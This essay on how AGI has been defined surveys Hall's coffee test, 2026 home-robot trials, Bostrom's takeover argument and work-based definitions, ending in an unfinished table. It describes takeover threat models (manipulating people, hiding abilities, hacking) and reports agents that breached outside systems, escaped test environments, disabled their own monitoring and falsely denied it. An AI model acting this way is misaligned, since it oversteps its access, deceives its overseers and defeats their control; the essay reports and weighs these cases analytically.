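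In Hall's test, a team places a robot at the door of an ordinary house or flat. The robot rings the bell or knocks, explains itself to whoever answers, and goes in once invited. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. The robot then has to find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, and will have to ask some, such as whether the householder takes sugar. Nobody may help it physically. Hall set no time limit and did not say in how many houses a robot must succeed.

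The robot has to use words as well as its body. It must persuade a householder it has never met to let it in, and understand both the words and the gesture when the householder points and says that the coffee is in that cabinet over there. The householder also sets the goal and can end the test by shutting the door.

Most of this is missing from the version people usually quote, which Goertzel and others published in 2012 and MIRI reprints. In that version, a machine has to go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee, including what the buttons on the coffee maker do. A robot could pass this test without meeting or speaking to anyone.

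### Why coffee?

Hall listed many skills that the robots of 2009 lacked, such as recognising gestures and pouring from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup. He thought the main advance would be using them all together for one purpose. In most robotics experiments, researchers define the task and arrange the scene beforehand. In a strange kitchen, the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them". It might discover that the only clean mug is behind the cereal.

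Developers could give the robot a database of every coffeemaker on the market, but Hall argued that programming the movements for each one would be impractical, because worktops, coffee tins and scoops vary too much. The robot would have to learn from examples and practice, and apply what it learned to new equipment. He guessed that a ten-year-old who spent a week practising in different homes could then make coffee in the vast majority of others.

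Hall called the test a *pons asinorum*, or "bridge of asses", after an early theorem in Euclid that weak students never get past. On that description, a robot that makes coffee has only cleared an early hurdle, just as a student who gets past the theorem has not yet mastered geometry. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, including Hall and Goertzel, 2012), which published the workshop's results, made the much bigger claim that the test was equivalent to a Turing test for AGI with a body.

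### The other scenarios, and a model car

Adams and colleagues described several other scenarios, most of which need no robot. In one, a machine learns a wide range of video games that its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound, the controls and the score. ARC-AGI-3 is similar, but it doesn't give players a running score. In another, a machine works through the primary-school reading curriculum and takes the same tests as the children. In a third, it retells a story as a film sequence or describes a film in words.

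Two scenarios involve going to school. In one, a robot or a character in a virtual world could attend a preschool with blocks, balls and a drama corner. In the other, a machine could join a real high-school class as a figure on a big screen. Hidden staff might see and hear for it, so that researchers could study its learning without waiting for better sensors. Researchers would judge it partly by how it got on with the other students, and perhaps by whether those students learned more or less with it there.

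In 2012 Goertzel proposed a separate test, the "robot college student", in which a robot would enrol at a university, take classes as people do, and earn a degree. MIRI tentatively ranked the tests from easiest to hardest: a half-hour Turing test with sound and pictures, the coffee test, the robot college student, and Nilsson's employment test, which requires machines to be able to do the jobs people are paid for. Progress has not followed that order. Language models can already do much of the written work for a degree, but no machine has passed the coffee test, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

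A question opened in 2020 on the forecasting website Metaculus also includes a physical task. Forecasters predict when somebody will announce a general AI system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions written for people. One successful assembly is enough. Building the model takes more finger dexterity than making coffee, but the robot doesn't need a householder's cooperation and can work at a bench its makers have prepared.

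A common objection to lists like this is that each task is narrow, so a bundle of unrelated programs could pass. Adams and colleagues worried about this too and called it the "big switch statement". The Metaculus question is meant to prevent it by requiring a single system, integrated enough to report its progress and name the parts while it builds the car.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The closest experiment to Hall's unfamiliar house comes from Figure, a California company that makes humanoid robots. In September 2026 it published tests of Helix 2.5, a neural network that controls the robot's whole body, in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where the company had collected no data. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules for each task. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking at most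 a minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold each towel so that the corners lay within an inch of each other. To make a bed, it had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third and leave the cover smooth. A trial counted as a failure if the robot didn't finish the job or a person stepped in for safety.

Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent. Figure had first trained the network on Index, a collection of videos that people record of their everyday activities with a phone app or wearable cameras, and then on the three chores in other places. A second network with the same design and chore training, but without Index, succeeded only 9 per cent of the time. Since the two networks differed in nothing else, this is good evidence that the broad training on Index raised the success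 rate. None of the chores made up more than 1.9 per cent of Index, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

*Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues, 2026) tested Apple's HALO system on a Unitree G1, the robot model HomeBody uses. HALO had learned entirely in simulation, from 300 hours of episodes in a thousand computer-generated rooms. The team tried six skills ten times each in six real home environments that nobody had scanned or mapped. The robot succeeded in 91 per cent of the 360 trials, with rates from 85 per cent for sitting on a chair to 100 per cent for crouching under an obstacle. The only objects it moved were boxes, which it pushed.

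Other tests used more controlled settings. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026, along with a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot packed car parts for Mercedes-Benz. In the same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid. Berliner Zeitung reports tests by the nonprofit RoboCurve in which a language model controlled two robot arms. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes how a machine from the start-up Gobano Robotics spent an 18-hour shift folding white towels at an industrial laundry in France.

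| System | Setting | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5 | 30 unfamiliar homes | Tidying, folding towels, making beds | 237 of 420 |
| HALO | Six unfamiliar home environments | Six movement skills | 91% of 360 |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Car production lines | Picking and packing parts | 96% |
| Gobano's robot | One laundry | Folding towels | 99.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis) | Simulation | Ten tasks | 61 of 100 |
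| GPT-6 Astra (RoboCurve) | Two robot arms | Putting a red block in a bowl | 19 of 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra (RoboCurve) | Two robot arms | A harder task | 2 of 20 |

Each tester chose different tasks and rules, so the table cannot be used to rank the robots, but it suggests that familiar surroundings help a great deal. Gobano's machine handles one kind of towel in one building and almost never fails, although it folds at only 68 per cent of a human worker's rate. In the two RoboCurve results, the same model went from near-perfect to nearly useless when the task became harder, so a robot should not be judged by a single task. In its 2026 review of robotics, Epoch AI found that most demonstrations show robots tuned to specific tasks in specific settings, and that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people.

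### The protocol step by step

Nobody appears to have published an attempt at Hall's whole protocol by early December 2026, although robots have done several parts of it.

None of the experiments above began outside a front door. HALO stepped sideways through half-open doors in 93 per cent of its real trials, but its builders did not test whether it could find a doorbell or turn a handle. Nor did any of these teams measure whether a robot could tell a stranger why it had come and wait to be asked in, though the explanation should be the easy part, because language models converse well enough to pass for people.

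To find the kitchen, the robot has to look for a room it can't yet see. HALO walked to a named object in 92 per cent of trials, but it can't search for one that is out of view. In three of its five failures on one longer task, it ended up crouching with its head turned away from the box it was supposed to push, and never found the box. HomeBody explored an unfamiliar kitchen, but it did not have to find the kitchen first. Alper Canberk, a researcher at Sunday Robotics, told WFTV in *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks* that many robot models have too little memory for jobs that span several rooms. His team is trying to solve this by giving the robot a three-dimensional map of the home, but a robot in Hall's test would have to make that map itself.

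The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025) is a better precedent for the search for supplies. It describes a robot arm that takes a spoken instruction and looks for a mug, working out how to open drawers with mechanisms it has never encountered. The arm then mixes coffee from a jar with water from a kettle, and it can adjust if somebody moves the mug while it is working. This is the closest published approach to Hall's test, but the arm cannot walk in from the street as Hall's robot must. It also mixes the coffee in a set ratio, whereas Hall's robot has to ask how strong the householder likes it and act on the answer.

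Sunday Robotics has given the most complete demonstration of making and serving coffee. In *The age of household robots might finally be here*, Jacobs describes its wheeled robot Memo filling an espresso machine's filter, pressing down the grounds, locking the filter in place, starting the machine and bringing the cup to someone. This was a company demonstration in a Mountain View kitchen, with no reported success rate, so it shows that a robot can handle the equipment but is little evidence of how one would do in a stranger's house. None of these experiments tested carrying a full cup through unfamiliar rooms, and Helix 2.5 carried nothing that could spill.

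Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen would be difficult for a robot even if its hands worked perfectly. A few amateurs have tested this by acting as the robot's body themselves, sending photographs to a language model and following its instructions. In late 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 guided a man around his London flat, mistook a saucepan for a kettle, and chose cocoa instead of the instant coffee next to it. He eventually got his coffee, with some help. GPT-5.5 later did the job in another home in six minutes with almost no mistakes. But a newer Claude model misdiagnosed an espresso machine as broken when its own instructions had been to press the wrong button. These are single anecdotes from different kitchens, but the mistakes had nothing to do with grip or balance.

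Figure's rule about safety interventions resembles Hall's ban on physical help. Home robots on sale are less independent. 1X lets owners of its Neo robot schedule a remote expert to supervise difficult jobs, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Hall did not mention remote control, but passing the test while a person steered the robot would not show that the robot was intelligent.

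Even a robot that was good at every step would often fail the test. If the protocol had seven steps and each succeeded 91 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the robot would serve the coffee in only 52 per cent of houses. The real rate may be lower, because a robot can complete a step and still be badly placed for the next one. In simulation, HALO got through doors 91 per cent of the time and reached named objects 98 per cent of the time, so it should have managed one after the other 89 per cent of the time. It managed 71 per cent, partly because it sometimes came through the door facing away from the object. Hall's opinion that coordination would be the major advance looks right.

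### Could a coffee specialist pass?

A robot that could only make coffee might pass the test, and its success would then be weak evidence of general intelligence. Hall conceded that programmers could write most of the necessary skills by hand, but he argued that anyone who just wanted coffee from a robot would find it much cheaper to build a coffeemaker into it. The only economical way to make a robot that can use other people's equipment, he argued, is to give it a general ability to learn, and such a robot could also learn similar household chores. Adams and colleagues added that this makes the test extremely difficult to cheat.

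A robot with a built-in coffeemaker would break Hall's rules, which require it to find the equipment in the house. A commenter on *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions* explicitly bans built-in coffeemakers as cheating.

Hall's answer works only if nobody wants to pass the test for its own sake. IBM built Deep Blue to show that a computer could beat the world chess champion, and a company might likewise spend far more on passing a famous test than the coffee is worth.

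The robots of 2026 give Hall's argument some support. Helix 2.5 coped with unfamiliar homes mainly because of its broad training. When Hu and colleagues trained HALO in a single simulated room, it sat on a chair in 43 per cent of trials in new rooms. With a hundred training rooms this rose to 81 per cent, and with a thousand to 84 per cent. These results fit Hall's idea that a child should practise in a variety of homes.

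But both systems learned to work in new houses without learning to do new jobs. Figure had to train Helix 2.5 separately for each chore, and a person has to write instructions and key poses for every skill added to HALO. A version of Helix trained to make coffee might one day pass the test in most houses and still be unable to make toast, which a householder could discover by asking for both.

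## Bostrom's superintelligence and action through people and networks

Hall's rules forbid anyone to help the robot make the coffee. Without that rule, a machine with no hands could pay the householder to make it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find people, computers or money it could use to act, even if its makers gave it only a text channel.

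### From better machines to borrowed hands

Bostrom started from a paper by I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he expected an "intelligence explosion", with each machine designing a better one. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) traces the idea to something Good wrote in 1959.

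Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine soon, and that somebody would probably do so before 2000. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often omit that condition when they quote him, as in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

Good's machine acts chiefly by designing other machines, and presumably people build what it designs. Good does not explain how the machine could do anything people did not want. Turing had not explained this either in 1951, when he predicted that machines would take control.

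Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute now called MIRI, tried to fill the gap in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In his draft, Yudkowsky (2006) complained that the word "intelligence" makes people think of Einstein, or of a brilliant professor who earns less than a duller executive, and so conclude that intelligence is no match for guns or money. He thought they should compare humans with other animals instead, because human intelligence produced both guns and money. Early humans had no strong claws or armour, but their descendants drive tanks. Charm and political skill also come from the brain, so a machine with much more intelligence in this sense might excel at them as well as at chess.

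Yudkowsky also considered the objection that a fast mind can act only as fast as the people and equipment it controls. A mind running a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he expected it to use that time to look for faster ways to act on the physical world. In his scenario, which Bostrom retells, the AI designs molecules, orders them from commercial laboratories by e-mail, and gets one person to combine them, through payment or deception. The molecules form crude machinery, which the AI uses to build better machinery.

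Bostrom pointed out that most of these steps, including finding a gullible accomplice, require no more than human intelligence. The exception is the design work, which the whole scenario depends on. Nobody has built such machinery, and a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human would still have to wait for slow experiments.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom listed six skills that would matter most to a machine trying to take control:

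| Skill | What the machine could gain |
|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Any other skill it lacks |
| Strategy | Plans that succeed against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | People who act for it or release it from confinement |
| Hacking | Computers, money, and control of infrastructure or robots |
| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance and new kinds of machinery |
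| Economic productivity | Money to buy services, equipment and influence |

He thought a machine that began with one or two of these could acquire the rest. It might hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act openly. It would eventually need machinery of its own, but one accomplice would probably be enough to get it started, because "a superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands". This machine resembles Wintermute in *Neuromancer*, which hires people, more than Colossus, which has missiles from the start.

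Katja Grace explains in her reading guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), that Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together. The list of superpowers is therefore less informative than it looks, because a machine that can out-persuade and out-plan all of humanity is powerful almost by definition. The main question is whether greater intelligence would give a machine such skills.

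### The argument step by step

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a handout from a seminar at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, sets out the book's central argument as a chain of claims. With the steps about action separated out, the argument has seven premises:

1. People can build a machine that is better than they are at AI research.
2. This machine or its successors will improve until they are superintelligent, perhaps very quickly. (Disputed)
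3. A superintelligence will be far better than people at persuasion, hacking, research and making money. (Disputed)
4. With these skills, a text or network connection is enough to gain control of people, money and machinery. (Disputed)
5. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. (Disputed, mainly by philosophers who think a very intelligent being would recognise what is right)
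6. Whatever its final goal, the machine will seek more resources and resist being switched off. (Disputed for machines with no long-range goals)
7. No government, company or rival machine will stop it in time. (Disputed)

It follows that a superintelligence would probably take control of the Earth's resources, unless its makers had given it goals that suit people.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 further ones on average, the total is 1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² + …, or about 1,667 improvements before progress stops. If each leads to 1.0006, the sum has no limit. So a tiny difference in this number could matter enormously, but nobody knew what it was for AI. It would also fall over time if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

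Almost everyone accepts that a machine can cause some physical effects by sending messages. This is a weak version of the premise that skill plus a connection brings control. Bostrom needs a much stronger version, in which the machine gains control despite opposition. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, observed that brains grew a great deal in the evolution leading up to humans without bringing any comparable power. Bostrom likened a superintelligence among people to a person among mice, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant among mice.

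Bostrom discussed why the United States did not use its decisive advantage to take over when it alone had nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949. He argued that governments avoid huge gambles, that a war of conquest would have brought appalling losses, and that people who seize power together must fear betrayal by each other. A single machine with one goal might face none of these restraints. This argument would not apply to a large team of AI agents that could disagree among themselves.

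The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, agrees that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone. But the reviewer has in mind a machine that can do anything any human has ever done and carry out long-term plans, which already assumes a great deal of practical power. The reviewer objects that the book does not spell out and defend its other assumptions.

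### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

If a superintelligence might use any connection it had, its makers could try to limit what it does on its own. Bostrom described four types:

| Type | What it does | How far it acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | It only gives an answer, and people decide what to do with it |
| Genie | Carries out a command | It chooses and takes the steps, then waits for the next command |
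| Sovereign | Pursues a broad and perhaps very long-range goal | It decides what to do next without waiting for anyone |
| Tool | Works like ordinary software, without pursuing goals | It usually does nothing until somebody uses it |

Grace notes in *Superintelligence 15* (2014) that an AI doing an office job on its own initiative would count as a "sovereign", even though the word suggests a ruler. She sorts the types of AI by how strongly the machine pursues goals and, separately, by how much say people keep in what it does. A program that read scientific papers and turned them into popular books would need little supervision, but it might not pursue any goal.

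Bostrom thought that the types differ less in power than in the precautions they allow. An oracle can tell its user step by step how to do what a genie would have done. Asimov's Machines are oracles of this kind, and they end up running the world's economy. But an oracle's makers can restrict it to a text channel, whereas a genie needs some means of acting on the world. A user can also tell a genie to stop, though this helps only if it still obeys.

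Supervision also has drawbacks. Grace points out that people are slow, so a machine that must ask before every decision may lose out to one that does not have to. A genie could describe its plan in advance, but it would have to summarise. If it misunderstood what its user cared about, it might leave out a detail the user would have objected to.

### AI that only advises

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that Yudkowsky's institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but does not try to get anyone to the airport. It compares routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Karnofsky suggested that a much more general AI could work the same way.

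In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky called this proposal a "planning Oracle". He had argued earlier that even a machine that only answers questions needs something like goals, because it must decide what to find out and which lines of thought to follow. Such a machine's plans may also be hard to check. A driver can see whether a route makes sense, but someone who asks for a plan to reform a country's banks may have to follow hundreds of steps without understanding the reasons for them.

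Bostrom worried that a powerful search for solutions might find one that nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning design seemed to lack necessary parts, but it worked as a makeshift radio, picking up signals from nearby computers and amplifying them. A powerful enough search for plans might also pass its test in a way its designers never imagined, with much worse results. The oscillator is evidence only that a search can find unexpected solutions, since it involved no intent to deceive and no attempt to gain resources.

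In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single mind with goals. One service might translate, another might design bridges, and others might develop new services. Each would have a limited task and a limited budget, and together they could do everything people want from a superintelligence. If he is right, people can get the benefits without building a sovereign.

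Even so, people might build agents because they work better. The writer Gwern Branwen gave two reasons to expect this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). One is economic, since a company whose trading program must wait for a person to approve each trade will lose to one whose program trades by itself. The other is that acting helps a system learn and think. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and which calculation to continue will give better answers than one that cannot.

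Developments since then mostly support Gwern's view. A language model that can search the web and run code answers many questions better than the same model without these tools, and companies have moved quickly from chat windows to agents. Drexler was also partly right, since customers usually give an agent a limited job. But he expected many specialised systems, and one general model often does all of these jobs.

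### Power from access and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the inference that greater intelligence brings greater power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People in the distant past had much the same brains as people today, but they could not alter the climate or fly to the Moon because they lacked today's knowledge, tools and organisations. On this view, humans rule over mice because of what billions of people have built up over thousands of years, and a single newcomer, however brilliant, would not inherit the property and authority that are part of it.

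In a modern society, somebody already controls almost everything worth having. Banks check who is asking for a loan, hospitals license their surgeons, and factories need permits and suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before an organisation trusted it with important ones. The organisation could still limit the system's permissions, audit it and keep a way to shut it off. Defenders can also use AI, for example to find flaws in their software before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a machine could surpass people at everything by a wide margin, as it does at chess. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

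Yudkowsky would answer that minds invented money and governments. That is true, but it took a great many minds, which also had bodies and time. Language models complicate the comparison because they learn from much of what people have written, so they do not have to rediscover it. They still lack accounts, property and legal authority. The dispute is therefore about whether a machine can obtain these from the people who have them, by persuasion, by earning money (companies have already let AI run small businesses) or by breaking into computer systems.

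### How persuasive is AI?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025) reports the largest experiment so far, in which Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. They measured how far people agreed with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message from the same model. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive version shifted opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

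Opinions about candidates are harder to shift. Lin and colleagues report in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) that before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the effects were about 10 points.

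These are large effects by the standards of political advertising, but changing an answer in a survey has no consequences for the respondent. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised earlier persuasion tests for this reason. Schoenegger and colleagues partly addressed this objection in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). They paid people for correct answers in a quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human argued for a particular answer. The human earned a bonus for succeeding. People went along with the model 67.5 per cent of the time and with the human 59.9 per cent. When the model argued for a wrong answer, people did worse and earned less.

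A language model has already persuaded people to do something that cost them money, and did it better than humans who were paid to persuade. But those humans were not trained persuaders, the sums were small, and the people who lost money thought they were giving the right answer to a quiz question. Misleading someone in this way is very different from recruiting an accomplice.

### Agents with access, given and taken

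Personal agents have gained a good deal of access without needing to manipulate anyone. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send e-mail and make purchases through any accounts their user connects. Meta offers a competing agent, Muse. Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

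Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this access comes from people, who can withdraw it. But they expected organisations to extend trust gradually, and millions of individuals gave agents access without waiting for a long record of reliability. Each agent has very little power because it can use only one person's accounts. The company that runs the model behind all of them could act through all those accounts, as could anyone who gained control of the model.

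Criminals and governments use agents to break into systems. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Some of the model's reports of obtaining information were false. A year later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

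These attacks show, as Bostrom expected, that software skill can bring access nobody agreed to give. They also support Narayanan and Kapoor, because people chose the targets and ordinary precautions would mostly have worked. However, many organisations do not take those precautions, and attackers can target the ones that don't.

Some agents have entered outside systems without anyone telling them to attack. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government didn't learn of the breach until September, so no Australian institution could respond for three months. Reuters reported in December that the European Commission planned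 to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and broke into other systems.

OpenAI also described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Bostrom's premise that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to remove obstacles predicts behaviour like this. An agent that was merely over-persistent in an ordinary task would behave the same way, and it could do damage without any plan to gain power.

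The incidents are evidence against the idea that a machine has only the access people deliberately give it, but much weaker evidence that it could turn such access into lasting control. No agent in these incidents acquired money or computers of its own and kept them while people tried to take them back, which would have been far stronger evidence for Bostrom's view.

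## Definitions by paid work, from Nilsson to OpenAI's charter

Bostrom treated making money as one of several routes to power, whereas Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, treated the ability to do paid work as the measure of machine intelligence. In 2005 he proposed replacing Turing's test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs people do. *Beyond the Turing Test*, published by Am I Stronger Yet?, describes the same change, from asking whether a machine can think to asking whether it can hold down a job.

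Herbert Simon's forecast of 1965 had also been about work, but Nilsson added a way of keeping score.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson took his jobs from America's Job Bank, an online list of more than 1,500, according to the slides of a lecture he gave at Stanford, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). Progress towards human-level AI would be the fraction of these jobs that machines could do acceptably. The Foresight Institute reprints the 22 jobs he gave as examples, which fall roughly into three groups:

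| Mainly manual | Usually needs somebody on the spot | Mainly information and conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Housekeeping cleaner, roofer's helper, farm or nursery worker, dishwasher, home health aide, small engine repairer, machine assembler, hand packer | Security guard, tour guide, retail salesperson, library assistant | Convention planner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, procurement and sales engineer, paralegal, lodging manager, proofreader, geographer, marriage and family counsellor |

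A machine without a body that did all ten jobs in the last column would score 45 per cent. Each job counts once, so the geographer carries as much weight as the retail salesperson, although millions of Americans work in shops and at most a few thousand work as geographers. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of them.

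Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate machine for each job. These systems would start with a limited but extensive set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve by learning. Adams and colleagues adopted this proposal as the goal of their AGI roadmap. It is close to Turing's plan to educate a child machine. But Nilsson's test does not require such a system, since a bundle of unrelated programs could also pass it.

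MIRI suggested running the test by choosing a list of economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. It admitted that this was a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass them all. But an unusually able person might do so after a lifetime of training, and a machine that needed no sleep could train much faster.

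### OpenAI's charter, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's 2018 charter also defines AGI in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but almost every part of this definition differs from Nilsson's test.

"Highly autonomous" rules out a program that drafts letters for a lawyer to correct, but the charter does not specify how much supervision is allowed. "Systems" is plural, so a collection of specialised programs might qualify, an outcome Nilsson wanted to avoid. "Outperform humans" is stricter than doing a job acceptably, but it could mean outperforming the average worker or the best one.

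A requirement to do "most" work is easier to meet than Nilsson's full list, and its meaning depends on what one counts. In an economy of 60 cleaners who each earn $30,000 a year and 40 lawyers who each earn $150,000, a machine that could replace only the lawyers would cover 40 per cent of the jobs but 77 per cent of the wages. If one counts wages, the machine could qualify as AGI even if it could do no physical work.

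"Economically valuable work" includes laying bricks and washing patients. It excludes unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, unless someone estimates the cost of hiring a replacement.

OpenAI has also defined AGI without referring to work. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the term for AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

### The clause in the Microsoft agreement

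What counts as AGI became a commercial question when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. Under their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording from then on in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before on a more definite standard than the charter's for their contract. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because this standard depends on profit, a company could reach AGI by selling a modest chatbot to enough people, but not by building a machine that did every job in the country at cost.

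In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The panel's decision would matter less than a declaration had before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models made after AGI. But OpenAI (2025) announced that it would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, so OpenAI still had a financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft had one to doubt it.

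On 27 April 2026 they removed that incentive as well. Under the new terms, as summarised by OpenAI (2026), the payments run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The summary does not mention AGI. Willison inferred that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the new principles OpenAI published that month give AGI less prominence than the charter did.

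### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

Surveys of researchers show how much a definition based on work depends on its wording. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey asked most of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people.

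An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. The answers were decades apart. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the questions in 2022 and again in 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. For each survey they combined the individual forecasts and found the year by which the chance reached 50 per cent:

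| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know why people gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job they expected to be among the last automated. People who have just been thinking about surgeons may well give a later date than those thinking about "tasks" in general.

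Another change of wording had a similar effect. In 2023 some researchers were asked for the year by which all tasks had a given chance of being feasible, while others were asked for the chance by a given year. The first group put the 50 per cent point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Forecasts that depend this much on phrasing are poor evidence about when AGI will arrive, and quoting only 2047 or only 2116 leaves out the survey's other answer.

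### How physical work dropped out

These surveys included physical work. The 2016 respondents forecast when machines would fold laundry and perform surgery. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about all the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median answers were that 21.5 per cent of these tasks could already be automated, and that there was an even chance of reaching 90 per cent within 25 years.

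By 2026 forecasters were using narrower definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel that had to consider only "primarily non-physical" occupations. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each of these occupations. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected that agreement by 2050.

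| Definition | Which work | Standard | Cost | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
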